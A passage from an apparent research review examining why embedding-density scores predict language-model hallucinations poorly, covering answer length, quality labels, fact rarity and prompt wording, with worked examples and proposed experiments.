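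This information has limited use for predicting summary quality, since readers rated the CNN/Daily Mail summaries only about a tenth lower. The classifier also gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to chat transcripts, although the model summarized the news much better. The RMD scores for the news fell between those for the BBC articles and the transcripts, which is closer to the order of summary quality.

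Short questions vary less in topic and style. PreciseWikiQA's inputs average about 38 tokens, while RAGTruth's average about 698. Many factual questions also share a template and differ mainly in a name. If a novelty score responds to topic and style, it will vary little among questions that share both.

Translation results give this idea some support. Ren and colleagues note that their translation datasets vary less than their summarization datasets because sentences are short. Plain MD on inputs detected the three most distant summarization domains with AUROCs of at least 0.974. For translation, its AUROCs were 0.900 on subtitles, 0.828 on software texts, 0.737 on the Koran and 0.668 on noisy online comments. The two tasks also used different models and domains, so text length may not be the cause.

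However, questions differ enough for a density score to distinguish them, since it separated the two trivia sets. The differences it detected had little to do with whether the model could answer correctly.

The correct answers in PreciseWikiQA average about six tokens, so replacing "Derby" with "Norwich" may move the answer's embedding considerably, but not necessarily further from the reference answers.

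Training a classifier on labeled errors can identify the directions that predict them. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran each RAGTruth prompt and response through a separate language model, then averaged its hidden states over the response's tokens. They trained a logistic regression on 15,090 of these averages, labeled by whether the response contained anything unsupported. On new responses, its AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on which of four language models produced the hidden states.

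Averaging therefore doesn't necessarily destroy the signal. The hidden states came from different models than the ones Agnimo and colleagues used, so the comparison with MD isn't exact. But it suggests that MD does badly on RAGTruth at least partly because it gives no extra weight to the directions that correlate with errors.

The classifier also performed worse on summaries than on questions. Its AUROC was between 0.858 and 0.870 on passage questions and between 0.770 and 0.838 on summaries. Oblovatny and colleagues found the same order with Mistral-7B. Summarization doesn't seem to be the easier task for methods that use hidden states to find unsupported statements within a dataset.

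### What counts as a good answer

The two groups of experiments also defined quality differently. Summarization experiments often use ROUGE, which measures word overlap, while RAGTruth's labels depend on whether the source supports the text. Short-answer tests often use exact match, which accepts only the reference answer, so "Derby, England" is marked wrong if the reference is "Derby". PreciseWikiQA avoids this problem by using a language model as the judge.

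An example from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) shows how far these definitions can differ. An article mentioned the London mayoral election without giving the year. A summarizer added "2016", which was correct and also appeared in the human-written summary. The table compares the summarizer's summary with two invented variants that are otherwise identical and accurate.

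| Year in the summary | Word overlap with the reference | Supported by the article | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Highest | No | Yes |
| 2012 | Slightly lower | No | No |
| None | Slightly lower | Yes | Yes |

Researchers had not agreed whether a summary may contain details that are true but unsupported by the article, like "2016". *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* describes one position, that added content is acceptable if it improves the summary and is true given the article and background knowledge.

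Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the content that summarizers add without support from the source is factual and can provide useful background. Word overlap, however, can miss hallucinations. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a summary can contain a great deal of hallucinated content and still get a high ROUGE score.

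True additions could even reverse a density score. Suppose a model knows more about familiar subjects, so it adds more background when summarizing documents about them. Suppose also that no summary contains both true and false additions.

| | Familiar documents | Novel documents |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a true addition | 40% | 10% |
| Summaries with a false addition | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate if additions must be supported | 50% | 30% |
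| Error rate if additions must be true | 10% | 20% |

If half the documents are novel, a perfect novelty detector has an AUROC of about 0.40 for detecting unsupported summaries and about 0.60 for detecting false ones. Both cases use the same documents, summaries and scores, but different labels.

There is some evidence that true background information added to the source's content did not cause the reversal on RAGTruth. The dataset's annotators labeled claims that the source does not support separately from claims that contradict it. True additions should mostly be labeled unsupported, since a claim that contradicts an accurate source is false. If they caused the reversal, MD should detect contradictions better than unsupported claims. But Agnimo and colleagues found that the ranking of all their scores was very similar for the two types of error. This doesn't rule out a difference in MD's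 AUROC between the two types, but it makes a large one less likely.

Quality measures can also favor one kind of score over another. According to Agnimo and colleagues, Santilli and colleagues (2025) showed that response length can bias both an uncertainty score and the measure of correctness used to test it. A score based only on length can then perform about as well as more elaborate methods.

Suppose the reference answer has six words and a model gives a correct 30-word answer that includes all six. Its precision is $6/30 = 0.2$ and its recall is 1, so their harmonic mean is 0.33, and a threshold of 0.5 would label it wrong. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.9, the negative log-likelihood is about 3.2 for this answer and 0.6 for a six-word answer. Sequence likelihood would then appear to detect an error, and a density score that falls with length would appear to miss it,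 even though the answer is correct and the model is equally confident about every word.

Agnimo and colleagues also cite Ielanskyi and colleagues (2025), who suggest combining several language-model judges because they found that the ranking of uncertainty methods changes substantially depending on whether outputs are labelled using ROUGE, other automatic measures or language-model judges. Some of the difference between published results on question answering and summarization may therefore come from how outputs were labelled.

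But the labels can't fully explain the difference in results. Distance also correlated with human ratings when Ren and colleagues mixed their summarization domains, so that result doesn't depend on ROUGE. And wording probably doesn't explain the failure on PreciseWikiQA, because the judge could accept a correct answer in different words.

### How answer length could reverse the score

Averaging over more tokens reduces noise, which could make long answers look more typical than short ones, whether or not the answers are true. This is only a hypothesis about density scores, but it follows from a simple model.

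Take one direction in embedding space, and suppose the hidden state of an answer's $t$-th token is

$$h_t = \mu + a + e_t .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all answers, $a$ is a deviation shared by all tokens of this answer, such as the effect of its topic, and $e_t$ is a fluctuation specific to the token. If $a$ has variance $\sigma_a^2$, and the fluctuations are independent of it and of one another and have variance $\sigma_e^2$, the sum of $T$ fluctuations has variance $T\sigma_e^2$. Dividing the sum by $T$ divides its variance by $T^2$, so the average over the answer has variance

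$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{T\sigma_e^2}{T^2} = \sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{T} .$$

MD divides the squared gap from the mean by the variance of the reference answers. If they all have length $T_0$, the expected squared distance of a new answer is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/T}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/T_0} .$$

Suppose the variance between answers is 1, the variance between tokens is 50, and the reference answers have 100 tokens each. The reference variance is then $1 + 50/100 = 1.5$.

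| Tokens in the new answer | Variance of its average | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The short answer has more than twice the expected squared distance of the long one, although the same process produces both. In a single direction, chance would often hide this difference. If the deviations follow a bell curve, a 200-token answer scores higher than a 25-token answer in about 36% of pairs. With ten independent directions of this kind, that falls to about 9%, because the chance variation partly cancels while the effect of length adds up.

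If longer answers also contain more errors, the score reverses. Suppose half the answers have 25 tokens and an error rate of 27%, and the other half have 200 tokens and an error rate of 85%. These are the rates for the shortest and longest fifths of Llama-2-13B's RAGTruth answers, although the lengths are invented. Long answers then make up 76% of the wrong answers but only 17% of the right ones. With ten directions, the AUROC is

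$$0.5 + (0.09-0.50)\times(0.76-0.17) \approx 0.26 .$$

This is close to the 0.23 that MD reached for that model, even though the example's score contains no information about errors other than length. The match depends on the chosen numbers, so it shows only that the effect could be large enough.

Oblovatny and colleagues point out that neighboring hidden states are strongly correlated because of syntax, meaning and the model's architecture, and they adjust their score to make sequences of different lengths comparable. But correlation doesn't necessarily remove the effect. If neighboring fluctuations have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further token, the expected squared distances become about 2.7 and 0.7, instead of the 2.0 and 0.83 expected for independent tokens.

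A more serious problem is that the model assumes the same mean at every length. If hidden states differ systematically between earlier and later tokens, their average shifts as an answer gets longer. Unusually long answers could then be as far from the mean as unusually short ones.

### Whether length fits the benchmark

The benchmark allows a rough check. If MD only ranked answers from shortest to longest, treating the shortest as the most suspicious, its AUROC would be one minus that of token count. Each cell of the table shows this prediction before the slash and the AUROC that Agnimo and colleagues measured for MD after it.

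| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.30 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.47 |
| LongWiki | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.35 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 0.34 / 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.60 |

On RAGTruth, the predictions have the right direction and roughly the right size. But the measured values are lower than predicted for all three models, so length probably isn't the only cause.

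Length explains the results on the other tasks less well. On PreciseWikiQA, longer answers are also more often wrong, and the averaging effect should be strongest for short answers (in the example above, the variance falls from 11 to 6 between five and ten tokens), yet MD is close to chance. On LongWiki, most answers have nearly the same length, but the score still reverses. On NonExistentRefusal, Llama-2-13B's errors are usually much longer than its refusals, so MD should be strongly reversed, but it ranks most pairs correctly.

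Length may not even predict errors in summaries. When Rathmayr and colleagues examined RAGTruth's three tasks separately, length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.712 on passage questions, but only 0.515 on summaries and 0.482 on descriptions of structured data. These figures combine responses from six models, so the relation could be stronger within one model. If the figures hold for the models in the benchmark, the averaging effect can't reverse the score among summaries alone, because short summaries might get larger distances but would not be right more often.

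The mix of tasks could still produce a reversal. Suppose that descriptions of structured data closely resemble one another and often contain errors, while summaries vary more and contain fewer errors. In the combined data, the error-prone descriptions would tend to be closer to the mean, so MD would have an AUROC below 0.5 even if it were at chance within each task.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

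Each explanation predicts a different change in the results when an experimenter alters one part of the setup.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | Ask the same questions with and without a passage, in a familiar domain and in a new one | The new domain raises the error rate mainly when the model has to read a passage |
| Features of the text | Compare summaries of documents with similar topics, styles and lengths | The score predicts errors no better than it does for questions that share a template |
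| Quality measure | Label the same summaries for truth, support and word overlap | The AUROC changes substantially with the label |
| Answer length | Compare answers of nearly equal length | The reversal disappears |
| Mix of tasks | Fit and test the score on summaries alone | The reversal disappears even without matching lengths |

The quality test needs the most new work, because someone has to check whether every unsupported claim is true. It also needs documents for which the model adds both true and false claims, or the labels for truth and support will be nearly identical.

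The tests for length and task mix could use RAGTruth's existing answers and labels, but Agnimo and colleagues have only 1,959 test answers per model. Splitting these into five length bands for each of three tasks would leave about 130 answers per group, and lengths would still vary within each band. Alternatively, the hidden states of 25 randomly chosen tokens could be averaged for every answer that has at least that many. This would remove most of the difference in noise without discarding the ends of long answers, where an unsupported claim may appear. If the AUROC on RAGTruth stayed near 0.27, the averaging effect could not be the main cause of the reversal.

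## Tests that vary the rarity of the fact and the wording of the prompt

Natural prompts mix rare facts with unusual wording, so a benchmark built from them can't show which of the two causes a model's errors. Experimenters can separate them by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Some ask the same question about well-known and little-known subjects, while others ask for the same fact in different words. Both changes can cause errors, though rarity usually has the larger effect. Hardly any of these experiments measured an embedding distance, so most test density scores only indirectly.

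### The same question about less familiar subjects

The finding that models know less about obscure subjects goes back to two studies from 2023. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, about 14,000 short questions generated from templates and Wikidata, a public database of facts. They measured a subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. Kandpal and colleagues instead searched a training corpus for the people, places and things mentioned in existing trivia questions. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as showing a strong correlation between popularity and what models know. Badhe and colleagues add that accuracy falls non-linearly as facts become rarer, and that learning a rare fact often takes disproportionately more data.

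Braslavski and colleagues extended these tests to long answers. Their dataset, RiDiC, contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They ranked the items in each group by visits to their English Wikipedia pages in 2024, then divided the group into three tiers, each with a third of the visits. The top tier for rivers has 81 entries, including the Rio Grande and the Yangtze, while the bottom tier includes the Pequonnock River in Connecticut.

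Three models wrote an open-ended description of each subject. A smaller model then split the descriptions into single claims, about 25 to 30 per subject, and checked each claim against either the subject's Wikipedia page alone or that page plus Wikipedia search results. The table shows the share of supported claims for the most popular tier and then for the rarest.

| Model and evidence | Rivers | Natural disasters | Car models |
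|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, own page | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5, with search results | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.76 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, own page | 0.58 → 0.25 | 0.72 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B, with search results | 0.55 → 0.29 | 0.70 → 0.48 | 0.52 → 0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, own page | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.58 → 0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with search results | 0.57 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.36 |

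Every model does worse on rare subjects in every row, but the true size of the gap is uncertain because the measured gap depends on the evidence the checker sees. A rare river may have a short Wikipedia page, so the checker can reject true claims that the page omits. Using search results reduces GPT-5's gap on rivers from 24 to 13 percentage points, but mostly because the score for popular rivers falls by 8 points. The score for rare rivers rises by only 3. The checker sees only five paragraphs for each claim, and passages from other pages probably displaced better ones from the river's own page.

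Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the descriptions with Wikidata, a check that doesn't depend on how much a Wikipedia page contains. GPT-5's root-mean-square error was 51 km for popular rivers and 99 km for rare ones, even though popular rivers are generally longer. Llama's rose from 84 to 223 km. These results also suggest that the models know less about rare rivers, although Wikidata has some errors, such as listing the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long instead of 156.

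Rare subjects also differ from popular ones in ways other than how much a model has read about them. For example, they share names with other subjects more often. English Wikipedia has pages for eight Colorado Rivers, and some apparent errors about a rare river could be true of another river with the same name.

### When a model can choose what to state

Giordano and Razniewski (2026) found a less consistent pattern in *Beyond Questions*. They asked three models to list every fact they could about a subject as short statements, and measured the subject's popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about it. There were 200 subjects in each of three popularity groups. Precision is the share of a model's statements that Wikipedia and web pages support, and recall is the share of the facts in those sources that the model stated.

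| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.472 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.434 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.690 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.472 |

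Each precision figure comes from 500 sampled statements, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.06 between two groups. The rise for DeepSeek is larger than that, but the small decline for Llama could be due to chance. The decline for GPT-5.4 is borderline, because several statements about one subject are not independent evidence.

GPT-5.4's precision fell as popularity rose, but its recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, so the drop in precision doesn't mean that it knew less about popular subjects. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and only 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and it told the model to return an empty list for a subject it did not know. GPT-5.4 could therefore give a few safe facts about an obscure subject, but had to go into more detail about a famous one. When Giordano and Razniewski varied the suggested number of facts in a separate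 experiment, GPT-5.4's precision was 66% with the smallest range and 52% to 55% with the largest ones.

When a user asks where Edith Hallam was born, the model can only answer or decline. The results from *Beyond Questions* therefore don't contradict PopQA, but they show that rarity doesn't necessarily raise the share of false statements when a model can leave out what it doesn't know.

### Invented subjects

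The extreme case of a rare subject is one that doesn't exist. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 concepts by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only names with no exact match in Dolma, an open corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Any substantive answer about such a concept is a hallucination, so researchers can identify hallucinations without looking up the correct answer.

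Jung and Gonen then compared these invented concepts with real ones that were either rare (at most 15 matches in Dolma) or common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare concepts, but only at 0.32 with the rate for common ones. Models therefore seem to respond similarly to rare and invented concepts.

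This comparison measures only whether a model answers, so a correct explanation of a rare disease and an invented explanation of a nonexistent one both count as answers. Responses that decline the question can also mislead, as Jung and Gonen found false information about related concepts in 17% of the 64 they examined.

When asked the same questions about invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B answered in 7.3% of cases and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. How a model has learned to respond to an unknown name matters at least as much as the name's absence from the training data.

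Warnings based on probability can also be less reliable for rare subjects. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers to which a model had assigned an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. Across PopQA and another trivia set, these errors were 10 to 35 times as common in chat models as in the same models before chat training. On PopQA, they were concentrated among subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia visits a month. A score based on perplexity would miss many of these errors, but the result doesn't show that a density score would catch them.

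### Popularity, training frequency and distance

Each of these tests measures rarity differently, and none of them measures the distance of a prompt's hidden state from a reference set.

| Test | Measure of rarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page | Whether a short answer is correct |
| Kandpal and colleagues | Mentions in a training corpus | Whether a short answer is correct |
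| Braslavski and colleagues | Visits to English Wikipedia in 2024 | Share of claims that Wikipedia supports |
| Giordano and Razniewski | Number of Wikidata statements | Share of statements that Wikipedia and web pages support |
| Jung and Gonen | Exact matches in Dolma | Whether the model answers or declines |

Popularity is an imperfect substitute for training frequency. In RiDiC, the correlation between visits to the English and Chinese Wikipedia pages was 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for disasters, so the choice between English and Chinese page visits can change which disasters count as rare. Even a corpus count is exact only for a model trained on that corpus. Jung and Gonen identify OLMo-7B as the one model they tested that was trained on the version of Dolma they searched.

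Most of these measures also apply to a subject as a whole, whereas the singleton-fact bound concerns how often the answer to a particular question appears in the training data. Einstein is a popular subject, but few documents may name his dentist. If difficulty is estimated from visits to Einstein's page, a question about his dentist's name is rated as easy as one about his birthplace.

If rare names raise a prompt's density score at all, the effect is probably largest in short prompts such as "Tell me about the Pequonnock River", where few other words dilute the average. Researchers could test this by computing density scores for the RiDiC and PhantomBench prompts.

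RiDiC's results hint that rarity could have the opposite effect on scores of the answer. The models used a smaller vocabulary to describe rare disasters and rivers than in the same amount of text about popular ones, although this difference almost disappeared for cars. A model that knows little about an earthquake may use phrases that suit any earthquake. If such generic descriptions lie closer to the average of a reference set, they would get lower density scores, even though more of their claims are false. This is only a possibility, but it would fit the benchmark results in which MD ranked errors as more typical than correct answers.

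### The same fact in different words

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Gonen and colleagues in which prompts with higher perplexity led to worse results. A prompt can have high perplexity because of odd phrasing, a rare name or both, so a test of wording alone has to keep the requested fact fixed.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to paraphrase factual questions and rewarded it when another small model answered the new version incorrectly. A paraphrase earned no reward unless a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, rated it as having the same meaning as the original. They also rewarded variety, because the paraphrasing model could otherwise have produced near-copies.

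The table shows their results on PopQA. The last two columns include only questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording.

| Model | Correct on the original | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6% | 37.3% | 81.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 36.5% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.7% | 46.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.5% | 8.3% | 17.6% |

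Unusual wording can therefore cause factual errors, even when a model has just answered correctly. GPT-5 was much more robust than the other models. However, the rewriter had learned from the mistakes of a 3-billion-parameter model, so one trained against GPT-5 might cause it to make more errors.

These rates don't measure the effect of ordinary rewording, because the rewriter was specially trained. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-3.1-8B failed on 55% of the trained rewriter's paraphrases and 34% of those written by the same small rewriting model without the special training. The judge can also wrongly accept a paraphrase that slightly changes the question, so a correct answer to the new question may count as an error.

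### Failures in one direction

The figures also exaggerate the harm from rewording because they leave out questions that the model first answered incorrectly, and so omit any answers that a paraphrase would have corrected.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a model always gets 100 right, always gets 700 wrong, and gets each of the other 200 right under half of its possible wordings. With the original wording, it will answer about 200 questions correctly, made up of the 100 it always gets right and about 100 of those that depend on wording. After a paraphrase, about 50 of those 200 correct answers become wrong, which is a failure rate of 25%. But about 50 answers that were originally wrong become right, so accuracy is still about 20% and the new wording is no harder than the old.

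Yu and colleagues provide data for estimating the net effect. They gave Qwen3-8B eight paraphrases of each question and measured its accuracy across all eight. Qwen3-8B wrote one set of paraphrases itself, and its paraphrases tend to stay close to the original question.

| Source of the paraphrases | Accuracy on PopQA | Accuracy on SimpleQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.7% | 22.2% |
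| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Rewriter trained to cause errors | 14.3% | 21.2% |

Accuracy is only about 3 percentage points lower on the paraphrases designed to cause errors than on the close paraphrases in each dataset. The two sets aren't perfectly matched, because the judge may have rejected paraphrases of different questions in each. Still, the difference is far smaller than you would expect from failure rates of 30% or 40%.

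Wording mostly changes which questions the model answers correctly. With the trained rewriter's paraphrases, Qwen3-8B answered 24.3% of PopQA questions correctly in at least one version, but only 3.8% in every version. This instability matters to users, but it is much less useful for predicting errors with a density score, which can work only if unusual wordings lead to more wrong answers overall.

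In an equal mix of the close and error-inducing paraphrases on PopQA, the error rates would be 82.9% and 85.7%. A detector that perfectly separated the two groups, but carried no other information, would predict errors with an AUROC of

$$\frac12+\frac{0.5\times0.5\times(0.857-0.829)}{2\times0.843\times0.157}\approx0.53 .$$

Training can also reduce some of the effect. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases from a different set of questions. The share of PopQA questions it answered correctly in every version rose from 3.8% to 8.1%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one version fell slightly. The model became more consistent about facts it could already recall, but did not seem to learn new ones.

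### Where the paraphrases moved in embedding space

Length and grammatical complexity don't explain why some paraphrases cause errors. Yu and colleagues found that the paraphrases that led Qwen2.5-3B to fail were similar in word count and depth of grammatical nesting to those it answered correctly.

They also measured how far each paraphrase had moved from the original question in embedding space. When they joined each question to the model's answer, the distance between the original pair and the new pair was larger for failures. This isn't evidence for density scores, because the measurement includes the answers. If the model first answers "Derby" and then "Norwich", the two texts differ partly because the answer changed, which doesn't happen when it answers "Derby" both times. A larger distance for failures is therefore almost unavoidable and can't show that the new question was unusual.

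Another difference is that a density score compares a prompt with a set of familiar texts, not with an earlier version of itself. A paraphrase can therefore be far from the original but in an equally familiar region.

### Spelling, word order and dialect

Typing errors make a prompt unusual without any intention to mislead. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes how to simulate the mistakes people make on different languages' keyboards. These errors consistently lowered performance, especially on tasks that require reasoning or a generated answer. Larger models weren't reliably more robust, and adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't help. The results cover many kinds of task, so they don't give an effect size for factual questions.

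Haller and colleagues tested factual knowledge more directly, although they used statements instead of questions. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They then measured how well three methods could distinguish true statements from false ones. Two methods used a trained classifier that took the model's hidden states as input, and the third used the model's own output to classify a statement as true or false.

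For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods separated unaltered simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. As the changes raised the statements' perplexity, the AUROC fell, and it fell faster for the model's own judgments than for the classifiers. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly in a standard test, so unusual wording lowered performance even when the model could answer the question in its usual form.

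These results are good evidence that novelty can interfere with access to a fact. Haller and colleagues also found that their measure of novelty, perplexity, correlated strongly with how often the statements' word sequences appeared in OLMo's training data. But some of the distortions are artificial, and judging a statement is a different task from producing an answer.

Perplexity also failed to predict the damage in two cases. First, topics whose original statements had higher perplexity weren't consistently more fragile. Electrical engineering had high initial perplexity but held up well, while high-school US history had low initial perplexity and deteriorated sharply. Second, translation harmed the separation more than any other change, but didn't measurably raise perplexity.

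Some natural varieties of language have similar effects. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models failed on reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they reliably solved in standardized English. They also cite a study of Indian languages in which performance fell when people wrote messages in the Latin alphabet, even where the model seemed to understand what the person wanted. A density score fitted to standard text might flag such messages, but withholding answers to them would disproportionately deny service to people who write this way.

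### Changing the language or the format

All 81 of the most popular rivers in RiDiC have pages in both English and Chinese, so descriptions of the same rivers can be compared across the two languages. GPT-5's share of supported claims was 0.74 in English and 0.50 in Chinese. For Qwen, which its Chinese developer trained on a large amount of Chinese text, the shares were 0.61 and 0.43.

Part of this drop probably comes from how the claims were checked. Chinese Wikipedia contains less evidence, and the Chinese checker was a different model. On a translated test set, Braslavski and colleagues found that this checker rated 53.9% of claims as supported, while human judges rated 61.7% as supported. That difference is too small to explain the whole drop, but missing evidence could explain much of the rest. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how many extra false claims a change of language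 causes.

A change of format can increase confident errors even when the new format is familiar. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues gave chat models the same trivia questions either in their usual chat template or as plain text to complete. With the template, Mistral-7B gave 1,630 wrong answers that had a probability of at least 0.95, compared with 864 without it. A Llama model gave 637 with the template and 108 without it. A chat model has seen its own template throughout its chat training, so novelty doesn't explain the increase. Some of these counts differ elsewhere in the paper, so their direction is more reliable than their exact size. They also cover only high-confidence errors, not all errors.

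Giordano and Razniewski asked for facts about the same subjects in six ways. GPT-5.4's precision ranged from 39% to 77% across these formats, a much wider range than they found between popularity groups. The most precise format required the model to choose from a fixed list of relations, such as place of birth, but its recall was 12%, compared with 25% for the standard prompt. The fixed list presumably steered the model toward safer claims, so the higher precision doesn't mean that any particular fact became easier to recall.

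An assumption built into a question can matter more than how unusual the question is. On average, the six main models in *PHANTOMBENCH* hallucinated in 16.2% of cases when Jung and Gonen asked whether an invented concept existed, and in 33.4% when they asked what it meant. "What does entermolecule chemistry mean?" implies that the term has a meaning, and the models often answered as if it did. Both questions use plain English, so a density score that responds to unfamiliar phrasing would probably not rate one as much riskier than the other.

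### Comparing the two effects

The results on rarity and wording can't be compared exactly because they have no common unit. One approach is to calculate the share of correct output that a model loses. If 74% of GPT-5's claims about popular rivers are supported but only 50% of its claims about rare rivers are, the relative loss is $24/74$, or 32%. The table gives the range of this loss across rivers, disasters and cars, next to the failure rate after one adversarial paraphrase on PopQA. The two studies use slightly different versions of Llama.

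| Model | Popular to rare subjects, own page | Popular to rare subjects, with search results | One adversarial paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18–32% | 12–20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40–56% | 31–46% | 37% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 40–57% | 31–47% | 37% |

For GPT-5, rarity has a larger effect than paraphrasing with either form of evidence. For the two small models, the ranges for rarity's effect with search results overlap with the effect of paraphrasing. But the figures in the paraphrase column are based on wording designed to cause errors, and they don't account for wrong answers that become right. For Qwen3-8B, the net loss between close and adversarial paraphrases was about 16% on PopQA and 14% on SimpleQuestions, well below the small models' losses from rarity.

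The comparison is limited because RiDiC contrasts the most popular subjects with the rarest and measures claims in long descriptions, while PopQA measures short answers. RiDiC's rarity effect also includes differences in Wikipedia coverage. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that rarity affects factual errors more than wording does in ordinary English questions, but it doesn't establish a precise ratio between the two effects. Wording could easily matter more in other settings, such as a language the model can barely process.

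### The crossed experiment

An experimenter would have to vary the rarity of the fact and the wording of the prompt independently to find out how each affects the density score. The simplest design uses four groups of prompts, covering frequent and rare facts in both familiar and unusual wording. The experimenter would record the density score for each prompt and whether the model's answer was false.

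Let $e$ be the error rate in a group. The subscripts give the fact first ($f$ for frequent, $r$ for rare) and then the wording ($f$ for familiar, $u$ for unusual). The average effects of rarity and wording on errors are

$$E_{\text{rarity}}=\frac{(e_{rf}-e_{ff})+(e_{ru}-e_{fu})}{2},\qquad E_{\text{wording}}=\frac{(e_{fu}-e_{ff})+(e_{ru}-e_{rf})}{2}.$$

Applying the same formulas to the mean density score gives the effects of rarity and wording on that score. The difference $(e_{ru}-e_{rf})-(e_{fu}-e_{ff})$ shows whether unusual wording does more harm when the fact is rare. Such an effect seems plausible because a model may be able to retrieve a weakly learned fact only through the phrases it first appeared in during training.

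Suppose the experiment gave the following results.

| | Familiar wording | Unusual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent fact | Error rate 5%, mean score 10 | Error rate 10%, mean score 30 |
| Rare fact | Error rate 60%, mean score 12 | Error rate 65%, mean score 32 |

Asking about rare facts raises the error rate by 55 percentage points and the novelty score by 2 points. Unusual wording raises the error rate by 5 percentage points and the novelty score by 20 points. If the groups are equally large and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the score distinguishes unusual from familiar wording with an AUROC of 0.92 but predicts errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55. A perfect detector of rare facts would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.80.

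The opposite result is also possible. If unusual names moved the hidden states much more than slang did, the same density score would detect rare facts. Comparing the four groups would distinguish these cases, but a single AUROC on natural prompts would not.

A convincing version would need several controls:

- Rarity should mean the number of training documents that state the requested fact, which requires a model with open training data, such as OLMo.
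- Rare and frequent names should split into the same number of tokens, or tokenization could produce a difference in scores that has little to do with knowledge.
- The unusual wordings should leave the name intact and include several types, such as slang, typing errors and odd word order. People should check that each still asks for the same fact.
- The error rates should include all questions, not just those that the model first answered correctly. A set of close paraphrases would show how much answers change after trivial rewording.
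- The reference set should contain other questions about both rare and frequent facts in familiar wording. Repeating the calculation with general web text would show how far the result depends on that choice.

With 1,000 prompts per group and error rates like those in the example, the standard error of the wording effect would be about 1.2 percentage points, or less if every question appeared in both wordings. That would be precise enough to detect a 5-point difference.

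None of the experiments described here reports density scores and error rates for all four groups. Haller and colleagues vary the wording and relate novelty to how well true and false statements separate, but they measure novelty by perplexity and don't also vary the rarity of individual facts. Yu and colleagues measure factual errors on original and reworded questions, and PopQA records the popularity of each subject. Splitting their results by popularity would give approximate error rates for the four groups, and running the same prompts through an open model would give the density scores.

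## Studies of what hidden states encode when a model recalls a fact

The experiments on rarity and wording changed the prompt and recorded the answer. Other researchers have compared the model's hidden states when it recalls a fact and when it guesses one. They found a difference that trained classifiers can use, but it mostly reflects whether the model has learned something about the subject rather than whether the answer is true. A density score also gives no special weight to this difference.

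### From a name to an answer

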